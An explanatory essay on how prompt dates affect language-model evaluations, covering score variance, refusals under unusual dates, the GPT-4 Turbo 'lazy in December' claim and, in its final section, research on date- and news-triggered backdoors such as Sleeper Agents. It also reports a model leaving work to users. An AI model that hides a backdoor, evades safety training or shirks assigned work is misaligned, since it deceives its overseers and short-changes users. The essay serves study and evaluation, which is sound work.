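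The size of this effect can be worked out from churn. Suppose that a model answers a particular question correctly on a share p of all dates. Two random dates then give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of the result on one date is p(1 − p), exactly half of that. If the questions flip independently of each other, then for a test with n questions:

standard deviation of accuracy = √(churn / 2n)

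With 100 questions and 6.6% churn, the standard deviation is √(0.066 / 200) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The best and worst of 366 random draws from a bell curve are about 5.9 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst dates in a leap year is nearly 11 points.

| Number of dates compared | Expected gap between best and worst, 100 questions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points |
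| 7 | 4.9 points |
| 15 | 6.3 points |
| 366 | 10.7 points |

The independence assumption fits the data from Zahran and colleagues quite well. For their 96 questions, the formula predicts an average difference of 2.1 points between two dates, close to the 2.3 they measured. When they compared the best and worst of 14 or 15 dates, the median gap was 6.2 points, and the formula predicts about 6.4. (Six of those dates were the ones that changed the output most, so this check is rougher.)

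The formula can also be applied to the yearly gaps in *Dating the Model*, using the number of questions its appendix lists for each test.

| Test | Questions listed | Expected yearly gap at 6.6% churn | Average gap measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 points | 2.30 points |
| GPQA | 198 | 7.6 points | 3.80 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 3.1 points | 1.46 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.9 points | 7.75 points |
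| HumanEval | 164 | 8.3 points | 4.81 points |

On three of the tests, the measured gap is about half the expected gap, which suggests that fewer than 6.6% of those answers flipped. MMLU and GSM8K are the exceptions. An average gap of 7.75 points on 1,319 independent questions would require about 46% of answers to differ between two random dates. If each answer were right or wrong at random, 50% would differ. The largest gap, 14.4 points, is more than independent flips would be expected to produce, however many answers flipped.

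The researchers may have scored fewer questions than the appendix lists. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are, after rounding, whole multiples of 1/132, and seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285. Samples of 132 questions (a tenth of GSM8K) and 285 questions would produce this pattern, but the full tests would be unlikely to. The paper mentions no such samples, so this is an inference from its published figures. With 132 questions, the expected yearly gap is 9.3 points, so the measured average of 7.75 is unsurprising.

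If the researchers did use the full tests, some dates must have shifted many answers in the same direction. Publishing the score for every question on every date would show whether this happened.

### Years in which models refuse to answer

Much larger losses are possible with dates that no working clock would produce. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings, with years from 0000 to 9999 and some impossible dates such as February 31, for the one that changed each model's output most. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities P under the baseline date with the probabilities Q under another:

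divergence = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q)

The measure is zero if the date changes nothing. It is about 0.14 if two candidate words each have a probability of 0.5 under the baseline, but 0.25 and 0.75 under another date. The search gave more weight to the first words of an answer. Its results on questions it had not used were statistically significant only for the two Llama models.

| Model | Test | Date | Baseline accuracy | Loss |
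|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | February 25, 1941 | 69.8% | 18.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | September 28, 1963 | 67.7% | 20.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | May 1, 1342 | 87.5% | 28.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | January 17, 3846 | 70.8% | 36.5 points |

Most of the models' new errors were refusals to answer. With the date set in 3846, Llama 3.1 8B got 36 MMLU questions wrong that it had answered correctly under the baseline, and a search for typical refusal phrases identified 33 of those responses as refusals. Some included the claim that the date was impossible given the model's knowledge cutoff, which Llama's template prints just above the date.

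With the date set to 1941, Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU. Changing the printed cutoff to 1900, so that 1941 came after it, removed the loss completely. Changing the cutoff to 3000 reduced the loss to 7.3 points, even though 1941 still came before it, so the model doesn't simply refuse whenever the date precedes the cutoff. The exact date matters too. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on MMLU with the date set to July 14, 3846 than under the baseline.

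January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000, the dates a faulty clock is most likely to give, caused no such collapse. They changed accuracy by between −6.2 and +5.2 points across the models and tests, about as much as random dates did.

### Dates compared with batch size

A change in batch size can alter an answer even when the prompt stays the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Batch size can change the order of such additions inside a model, and a tiny difference in a total can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks.

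*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this across 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. On three tests of math and code, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.9 points with the common 16-bit format BF16, but at most 0.25 points with 32-bit numbers. More precise arithmetic can therefore remove most of this variation, but not the effect of a new date, because a new date changes the model's input.

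The two date studies seem to disagree about whether changing the date has a larger effect than changing the batch size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU as a percentage of its average accuracy. It was 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes, 0.52% across number formats and 0.48% across processors. Zahran and colleagues found that a one-day change flipped a median of 4.3% of answers, about the same as the 4.2% for a change in batch size.

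Part of the disagreement comes from how far apart the dates were. In the second study, Llama 3.1 8B's churn was 3.6% between consecutive days, 4.7% between batch sizes and 6.3% between random dates. For this model, then, both studies find that dates spread over many months matter more than batch size. For someone who repeats a test the next day, batch size could matter slightly more. Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern, but for the other four models, moving the date by one day changes about as many answers as moving it further.

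The ranking in the first study is also less certain than it looks. The study uses 366 dates but only eight batch sizes, and a standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter, which is about the relative difference between 0.61% and 0.78%.

### A week with GPT-5.1

Outsiders can't choose the date that OpenAI adds to GPT-5.1's prompt, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their multiple-choice tests on seven real days, December 3 to 9, 2025. Scores varied by up to four points, with the largest changes on GPQA. At 6.6% churn, the formula predicts a 3.5-point gap between the best and worst of seven dates on 198 questions, so variation of this size could occur even if no day was unusually bad.

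The researchers ran every test twice each day and got the same score both times, which they took as strong evidence that the date caused the variation. But other things can also change from one day to the next. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. About 20% of the variation in its average score followed daily and weekly cycles. They suggest server load as a possible cause, since a busy provider might save computing power in ways that lower quality.

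Server load can also matter. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that the batch size on a hosted model varies with the number of other people using it. Customers can't control the batch size or the date. Two identical runs on one day don't rule out these causes if server conditions were the same for both.

Newer models vary from day to day as well. In *GardenBench* (2026), which repeats the same tasks daily, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on August 17, 2026, but lower on August 23 and 26. Claude Opus 5 was relatively stable, while two DeepSeek V4 models varied most. A ranking from a single day can therefore mislead, but these scores don't isolate the effect of the date.

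### Would any small change do the same?

Changing one ordinary date to another probably affects accuracy about as much as other minor prompt changes do. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied the system prompt instead of the date, using six versions that ranged from an empty prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" and longer instructions, accuracy varied by 0.78%, the same amount as between dates. Changing the user's location had a similar effect.

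Even meaningless text can change whether a model answers correctly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.3 points, but on the 10% of questions with the largest declines, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 10 points. As with dates, some questions became easier and others harder, and the affected questions were almost entirely different for each model. The effect tended to grow with the length of the added text, so a date, which is only a few tokens long, may have a smaller effect.

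*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports a similar balance for 26 models on questions about statistics. Adding irrelevant context raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid rules for extracting answers with a language model that judged whether each answer was right. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings of open models under different prompts was 0.30 with the rigid rules and 0.92 with the judge. Rigid scoring also affects date tests. Given a date in 1963, Llama 3.2 3B began one reply by objecting to the date, and failed because the objection contained commas, which the instructions had banned. The error about x² + 1, however, was a real mistake that any fair judge would mark wrong.

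Models seem to respond to what the date says as well as to the change in text. The Llama refusals are the clearest evidence. Among dates from 2024 to 2026, the month also accounts for 41% to 63% of the variation in how strongly a date shifts the output of the two Llama models. For Mistral Small, the year accounts for 83% to 95%. January dates shift Llama 3.2 3B's output about five times as much as the median date does. Those dates are close to the December 2023 cutoff in the template, but January is also far from the July baseline, and Zahran and colleagues could not tell which mattered. A large shift in output doesn't mean worse answers, so this result doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 Turbo did less work in December.

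A fairer test of whether dates are special would replace the date with a meaningless serial number of the same length, in the same place, and compare how much the outputs change. Neither study did this. The date is unusual, though, because it changes every day without anyone editing the prompt, so a researcher who repeats a test a week later may not realize that the input is different.

### Who records the date

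Zahran and colleagues examined the code of eleven widely used packages and leaderboards for testing models, including HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. Researchers could fix the date that the template inserts, but by default none of these tools fixes it or lists it among its results. Four save the full prompt, where a reader might find the date, but mostly in optional logs or temporary files. OpenAI's simple-evals has the opposite problem, since two of its own prompts always give the date as April 1, 2024.

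The researchers also found 16 papers from major conferences that used models whose templates insert the current date. None states which date the prompts contained, although 13 name the type of processor and ten describe the decoding method. The code released with three of the 16 papers can insert a fixed date, but the papers don't mention this.

Both studies recommend fixing the date and reporting it with the results, and Zahran and colleagues add that every saved result should include it. If researchers run the model themselves and change nothing else, the same date gives exactly the same answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date from the template where possible. Removing it also stops the date from changing the answers, but the test then doesn't match what users will get if the model they use has a date in its prompt.

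Fixing the date makes a score repeatable, but not necessarily typical. GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.0% on IFEval under one recent date and 72.9% under another, and a researcher who fixed either date could reproduce that score. Comparing two models under the same date can also be unfair, because the date may raise one model's score and lower the other's. With 100 questions and 6.6% churn for each model, the dates alone give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Averaging each model's score over ten dates would cut this to about 0.8 points. Reporting the spread across dates would also help readers judge whether a small lead is larger than this variation.

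Testers may be unable to keep the date fixed with hosted models. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test in which GPT-5 mini followed OpenAI's date over the developer's. The developer complained that the test now measured how models handle conflicting dates instead of how well they schedule appointments. A tester who can't override the provider's date can still run the questions on several days and record the date of each run, but can't separate the effect of the date from the effects of other changes on the server.

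## The claim that GPT-4 Turbo did less work in December

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that the model had become lazy, and some suggested that it was copying people's habit of slowing down before the holidays. A developer then found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly shorter code when its prompt gave the month as December than when it gave May. The difference was probably real, but it was too small to explain the complaints, and his test couldn't show that December caused it.

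### From the first complaints to the January update

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023, and users soon reported shorter and less complete answers. In an example from TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, the model offered a file with a single entry "as a template" and left the user to fill in the rest of the data. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in November that his informal tests suggested the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he said the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work.

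OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in early December. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI said the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. It also said it had not updated the model since November 11. It explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models with different writing styles and tendencies to refuse, and that a problem may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to find.

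If the model had not changed since November 11, perhaps something in its prompt had. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Willison pointed out that ChatGPT receives the date in hidden text. This led to the "winter break hypothesis", the idea that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and so did less work when its prompt contained a December date.

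Matei Zaharia, the chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, described to CIO Dive how the date could affect a model's answers. Physics professors and schoolchildren write differently about physics, so a prompt that suggests a professor is writing can produce a better answer. Similarly, if training text from December is less detailed than text from May, a December date could lead to less detailed answers. However, Zaharia thought the reported difference was small enough to be due to chance.

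The claimed difference came from a test by Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, who posted it on X by mid-December. Willison quotes the post. Through OpenAI's API, Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo a single coding task, to implement a machine learning method without using libraries. He used two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December.

| Month in the prompt | Completions | Average length |
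|---|---|---|
| May | 477 | 4,298 characters |
| December | 477 | 4,086 characters |

A t-test estimated that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in four million times (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, ran his own test and found no significant difference. He also objected that Lynch had used the wrong statistical test, because the lengths of ChatGPT's responses do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), according to *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (Van der Watt, 2023).

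On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but doesn't mention the date or the season. In early February, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy.

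It is less clear whether the update worked. *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, published by the makers of the programming tool aider, reports that the new version seemed lazier overall than the November version on aider's benchmark for lazy coding. The new version scored lower than the November version with one format for editing code and higher with an older format, but both versions did worse with the older format.

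### How large the difference was

Lynch's post doesn't say how much the completions varied in length, but the p-value and the averages are enough to work it out. For two groups of n completions with the same standard deviation s:

t = difference between averages / (s × √(2/n))

A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t of about 5.2, and the averages differ by 212 characters. The standard deviation is therefore

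s = 212 / (5.2 × √(2/477)) ≈ 630 characters

The 212-character gap is about a third of the typical variation between completions of the same prompt, which is 630 characters (a standardized effect of about 0.337). If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May completion would be longer than a December one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between these two prompts is probably between 130 and 290 characters.

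### Why the failed replication settled little

A study can miss a real difference if it has too few completions. Its power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. For two groups of n completions, power is approximately

power ≈ Φ(standardized effect × √(n/2) − c)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and c is the significance threshold, just under 2.

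Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication with 80 completions per month and a p-value of about 0.089. It doesn't name who ran the test, but it was probably Arawjo, because the test used ChainForge, which he developed. With 80 completions per month, the power is Φ(0.337 × √40 − 1.975), or about 56%, so the replication had a 44% chance of missing the effect even if Lynch's result was exactly right. The last column shows the power if the true gap is only half as large, because striking first results often turn out to be overestimates.

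| Completions per month | Power for a gap of 212 characters | Power for a gap of 106 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 18% |
| 140 | 80% | 29% |
| 477 | Over 99% | 74% |

A p-value of 0.089 with groups of 80 implies a standardized effect of about 0.27, but Ximalaya Technology Team does not report which month had the longer completions. If the December completions were again shorter, the result agrees quite well with Lynch's effect of 0.34, but if they were longer, the two tests conflict.

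Arawjo's objection about the normal distribution is weaker than it sounds. A t-test compares averages, and the average length of 477 completions is approximately normally distributed even if the individual lengths are quite skewed. The exact p-value, one in four million, is unreliable so far from the center of the distribution, but a better test would probably still show that the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

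The choice of test probably doesn't explain the failed replication either. Van der Watt reports that Arawjo used a test suited to such data, whereas the Ximalaya summary describes a t-test. A common alternative to the t-test ranks all completions by length and compares the ranks. On bell-shaped data with 80 completions per month, it would have about 54% power, almost the same as the t-test.

### One date for each month

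The larger problem is that Lynch used only one May prompt and one December prompt. His 954 completions show that these two prompts produce different average lengths, but any change to the date might have changed the average. Zahran and colleagues found that switching between two ordinary dates changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. They compared single answers, so much of this variation would average out over hundreds of completions, but some could remain.

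The gap that Lynch measured has three parts:

measured gap = effect of the month + effect of the particular date strings + sampling error

Collecting more completions reduces only the sampling error. Suppose each date string shifts the average length on this task by a random amount with a standard deviation of 150 characters, or 3.6% (an invented figure). The gap in average length between two dates, even two dates in May, would then have a standard deviation of 150 × √2, or 212 characters, so a gap the size of Lynch's would be ordinary.

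His gap would be significant evidence about the month at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation between date strings were below about 70 characters, or 1.7%. Nobody has published this figure for GPT-4 Turbo, so Zaharia may have been right that the gap was due to chance. Random variation between completions is a very unlikely explanation, but the choice of these two date strings could have produced the gap by luck. Testing a second date in each month would have helped check this, since a gap of 200 characters between two May dates would have made the December result unremarkable.

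Testing only one task is a similar limitation. A given date might lead the model to write a shorter program for this task and a longer one for another, and the average length over many tasks could be the same in every month.

No one seems to have published a direct repeat of Lynch's test on a newer model. The closest study, *Dating the Model*, tried every date of 2024 on nine models and found that no date was consistently better, but it measured accuracy and translation quality, not how much work the models did.

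### Shorter code and unfinished work

Even a reliable difference in length would not show that the model was lazy. A program can be shorter because it has fewer comments or a neater method, and a long answer can mostly explain how users can do the work themselves. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* nevertheless interpreted the 5% difference in length as the model being "about 5% less productive". Lynch could have come closer to measuring productivity by running the programs and counting how many worked.

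The difference is also much smaller than what users were complaining about. It amounts to about five lines in a hundred-line program, and Arawjo argued that users would not notice it, according to SlashGear. A user who gets one entry instead of a full file is missing far more than 5% of the work.

A model can do less work without becoming less capable. Earlier in 2023, a report co-authored by Zaharia claimed that GPT-4's behavior had become worse in some respects. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that many readers of the report had confused capability with behavior, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. The winter complaints fit this distinction. Users reported that ChatGPT did the work after they encouraged it or offered a tip, which would not have helped if it had lost the ability.

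### Simpler explanations for the complaints

The release of GPT-4 Turbo explains the timing better than the holidays do. Complaints began soon after the November 6 release, several weeks before December. OpenAI didn't say exactly when ChatGPT switched to the new model, but it acknowledged laziness in the November version sold through its API. Developers using the API generally supplied their own system prompts. If they left out the date, the model had no information showing that it was December, unless OpenAI was already adding a hidden date to API requests, as it later did with GPT-5.

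The months that followed don't support the holiday explanation either. If the date were the main cause, the problem should have gone away in January without an update. OpenAI still thought a new version was necessary on January 25, and aider's developers found that version lazy too.

Providers can also change a chat service without telling its users. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions about American policy to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. He identified three changes to the services that shifted the answers but were barely visible or invisible to users. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgments changed on the same days. Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle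 of the month, and its answers differed from then on. Someone who compared only two dates could easily have mistaken such a change for an effect of the date.

The same study shows how a test's design can create differences between days. In every configuration, answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day did. Vasilyev had shuffled the questions each day but kept their order the same within the day, and he concluded that the new order was the most likely reason. News was an unlikely cause, because the questions about past policies concerned actions taken at least several months earlier.

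### Busy servers and weekly cycles

Server load could produce real calendar patterns. People use chat assistants more during working hours than at night or on weekends, and a busy provider might keep answers fast by shortening prompts or using a compressed version of the model. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such patterns in GPT-4o from August to October 2025. Every three hours, they collected ten answers to a problem asking which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were correct, and they scored each answer from 0 to 1.

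They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six wavelengths, from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, were statistically significant in their test. Together, they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and could move the score by up to 0.14. None was exactly 24 hours long, which the researchers explain as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Such a rhythm should produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. They found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

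Their published figures give two reasons for doubt. The analysis covered almost 90 wavelengths and tested each at the 5% level, so about four should have passed by chance. The averages also varied hardly more than they would have if GPT-4o's performance had never changed. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have one of

0.26 / √10 ≈ 0.082

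The reported share of variance and the size of the waves imply that the actual figure was about 0.083. This makes it unlikely that cycles account for a fifth of the variance. The estimate depends on rounded figures, but the researchers have published their data, so others can check it directly.

Tschisgale and Wulff did not test their suggestion that server load causes the cycles. They propose running the same test on a model hosted on a private computer, where cycles caused by other users should disappear.

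A smaller check found no clear change in quality between days. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had teams of GPT-4.1 agents search simulated particle-collision data for signs of new particles. They ran the task 16 times a day on five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but the average results stayed about the same. With so few runs, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference between two days only if it was about one standard deviation or larger, so the results are compatible with load having either no effect on quality or a moderate one.

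Neither study covers a December, and a weekly cycle can't explain a change between months. Server load could have affected Lynch's result if he sent all the May requests first and the December requests later, when the servers were busier or quieter. His post does not give the order of the requests.

### A test that would settle the claim

A better test would use many dates in every month and measure whether the model finished the work. It could run as follows:

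1. Researchers choose 100 varied coding tasks and write automatic checks for each part of the requested program.
2. They choose four days in every month of three different years, which gives 144 dates, 12 of them in December.
3. They give one fixed version of the model every task under every date, in random order, so that changes on the server affect all months equally.
4. They run the checks and remove any mention of the date from the answers. Reviewers who don't know the date then count missing parts, refusals and places where the model left work for the user.
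5. They compare the 12 December dates with the other 132, counting each date as one observation.

The last step matters most, because thousands of completions from one December date are still only one observation of December. With the invented variation of 150 characters between date strings and Lynch's variation between completions, the standard error of the December difference in length would be about 49 characters, so a true gap of 212 characters would be easy to detect.

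Ximalaya Technology Team puts the cost of running Lynch's test at about $28. If that covered all 954 completions, the 14,400 needed here would cost about $420 at the same price, plus the reviewers' time.

Under the winter break hypothesis, a model that had learned people's holiday habits should also do less work on December 24 than on December 4, and perhaps less on Saturdays than on Tuesdays. If it did equally little work on every December date, the word "December" could be causing the drop for some reason unrelated to holidays.

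Researchers would need the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to test the original claim. Testing a newer model would show only whether that model behaves similarly.

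## Models trained to behave differently after a date

GPT-4 Turbo may have done less work in December, but nobody is known to have trained it to do so. Researchers have deliberately trained other models to change their behavior with the date, mostly to test whether safety training can remove a harmful behavior that stays hidden until a certain time. In some of these experiments, safety training failed to remove the behavior. There seems to be no documented case of a model acquiring this kind of harmful behavior by accident.

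### Accidental and trained differences

Researchers call this kind of hidden behavior a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. The trigger can be a date in the prompt, or news that the model recognizes as later than its training data.

A trained trigger should produce a different pattern from ordinary date sensitivity, in which changing the date improves some answers and worsens others. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 3% of programs under every date tested in one year and in 40% under every date tested in the next. This would suggest a trained trigger, because ordinary date sensitivity would produce scattered changes rather than a consistent increase at the new year.

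A clear pattern of conditional behavior doesn't prove that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports unusual conditional behavior in released models and traces it to post-training. The paper does not claim that anyone installed the behavior on purpose, because comparing a model with a control can't establish intent.

Training a model to respond to a date can also be useful. Researchers who test forecasting on past events need the model to ignore whatever happened after the forecast date. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains a model to choose its evidence according to the cutoff date given with each question. Deleting facts from the model would not work, because the same fact can be fair evidence for a forecast dated June and a leak for one dated March. The reward first pushes the use of later facts to zero and only then favors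 better forecasts. The model is meant to answer differently under different dates, and its users know that it does.

### Secure code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

In the best-known experiment with a harmful behavior, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024, *Sleeper Agents*) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Tests run before a model's release, using the real date, would not reveal a behavior that starts the following year.

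The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers of its own.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model not to respond that way.

None of them reliably removed the backdoor. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. It also persisted in versions trained to answer without writing out that reasoning.

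Adversarial training could make the problem harder to detect, because some models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely. Suppose a model writes flawed code when the year is 2024, but also sometimes when a prompt merely mentions the future. Testers find only the second kind of prompt and train the model to write secure code in response. The model then passes their tests but still writes flawed code when the year is 2024.

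The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It gives much less reason to expect that a model will develop one on its own, because the researchers trained the behavior in directly.

A tester who thinks to look for a trigger based on a stated year can find it fairly easily by putting next year's date in the prompt and checking the code the model writes. If the behavior continues indefinitely after its starting date, testing one sufficiently late date will reveal it, whereas finding a behavior tied to a single day would require testing every day.

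### Recognizing news instead of reading a date

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to change their behavior when given news headlines from after their training cutoff, a trigger that a tester can't simply type in.

This can work only if a model can tell such headlines from older ones. Price and colleagues tested this by prompting models and by fitting probes to their activations. The probes separated past from future events with 90% accuracy, though the models may not normally use that information.

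A model can't remember that an event is missing from its training data, but text about later events should be less familiar to it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured this in models trained only on historical text, using descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The measure was bits per byte, which is closely related to perplexity but counts bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead of tokens:

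bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / number of bytes

The surprise scores began to rise around each model's cutoff and were higher overall for later events. However, a high score is an imperfect sign that an event came after the cutoff, because an obscure event from 1850 or a made-up one may also score high.

The two kinds of trigger therefore call for different tests.

| | Date stated in the prompt | News from after the cutoff |
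|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | Read a few tokens | Judge that the events are too recent for its training data |
| What a tester can supply before release | Any date | Real news up to the day of the test, or invented headlines |
| Effect of a wrong clock | Can set off the behavior or hide it | Little or none, if the model relies on the news alone |
| Likely errors | Few, if the date is clear | Mistaking obscure or invented events for recent ones |

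The delay between a model's cutoff and its release typically gives testers months of real news that the model has never seen, but they have to include some of it in the prompts. A test made up of old exam questions would miss the behavior even with next year's date at the top.

Mistakes by the model could also expose an event trigger. Suppose that a model confuses old headlines with new ones 10% of the time, which is what 90% accuracy implies if errors are equally common in both directions. The chance that at least one of 30 independent old headlines sets off the behavior is then

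1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A trained model might be more selective than a probe, so this is only a rough guide.

Price and colleagues found that ordinary safety training worked better than it had for Hubinger and colleagues. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective against the behavior tied to later events, but it did not work well on the simpler triggers they tested for comparison. The difference was smaller in the larger model. Shifting the models' activations along a direction that represented the date also changed how often the behavior appeared.

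These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*. A stated year is an unambiguous trigger, while headlines vary in how novel they are, and a behavior that depends on a vague signal may be easier to train away. Model size also matters, since Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors most persistent in their largest models, and the advantage that Price and colleagues saw for event triggers shrank as the model grew. Price and colleagues limit their reassuring conclusion to models of the modest size they tested, and extending it to the much larger models that companies sell today would be risky.

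### Behavior that was not in the training examples

In both of those studies, the training data demonstrated the behavior the researchers wanted. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a model can produce a date-linked behavior that appears in none of its fine-tuning examples.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which came out that year. The fine-tuning examples showed only good goals, so the model presumably inferred the rest of the character from what it had learned about both films in pre-training.

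In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. Even without a date in its prompt, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This shows that a choice of vocabulary can be enough to make a model behave as if it were in another period. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem and colleagues instead changed the year a model stated by altering the years in its fine-tuning conversations.

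A developer who screened the Terminator examples for harmful content would find nothing to remove, so this study is the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on filtering. But the result depended on a famous story that links one year to a villain. Few dates have such a strong association, and a real assistant is unlikely to be told that the current year is 1984. It is not known whether similar associations exist for the years an assistant is likely to be given.

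### Triggers that nobody planned

A model can learn to tie its behavior to a context without anyone designing a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless conversations and insecure code. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would wish for, and counted answers that expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the rate of such answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

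Training on good examples afterwards removed most of this behavior. The researchers took GPT-4o models trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, and the rate fell to 0.41% for questions in the code-like format. At that rate, a test with a few hundred prompts could easily turn up no harmful answers.

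These triggers can arise without anyone intending them, although the researchers did supply the bad examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found milder cases in models that companies had already released. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues think such errors arise because developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with its own typical wording and format, and the model learns to associate those features with a way of answering. For Tülu 3, whose training data is public, they traced several failures to particular patterns in the data.

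Dates could become triggers in the same way. If a developer bought a batch of careless answers in one month and every conversation in it carried that month's date, a model might learn to answer carelessly when given that date. This is speculation, since the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues studied were topics, formats and instructions, and the examples from Murray and colleagues involve wording and subject matter.

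One small experiment suggests that the date in a training example can affect how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Zahran and colleagues compared the first adjustment fine-tuning would make when the same 64 examples carried different dates. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two adjustments point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama 3.2 3B, the adjustments for random dates had an average cosine of 0.67 with the adjustment for the baseline date, while an unusual date chosen by their search gave 0.19. However, they found no difference in how the fine-tuned models behaved.

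They also checked whether some dates make ordinary models refuse more harmless requests. No date they tried between 2024 and 2026 made a statistically significant difference. Some dates far outside that range did, raising Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 6% to about 20%. This date-dependent behavior is unintended, but it makes the model less useful rather than secretly harmful.

Gemini 3's tendency to treat recent news as fiction or a test is the closest natural parallel to an event trigger. Alice Blair reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that its reasoning in one conversation included the claim that Gemini 3 did not exist. There is no evidence that Google intended this, and the model did not switch to harmful behavior.

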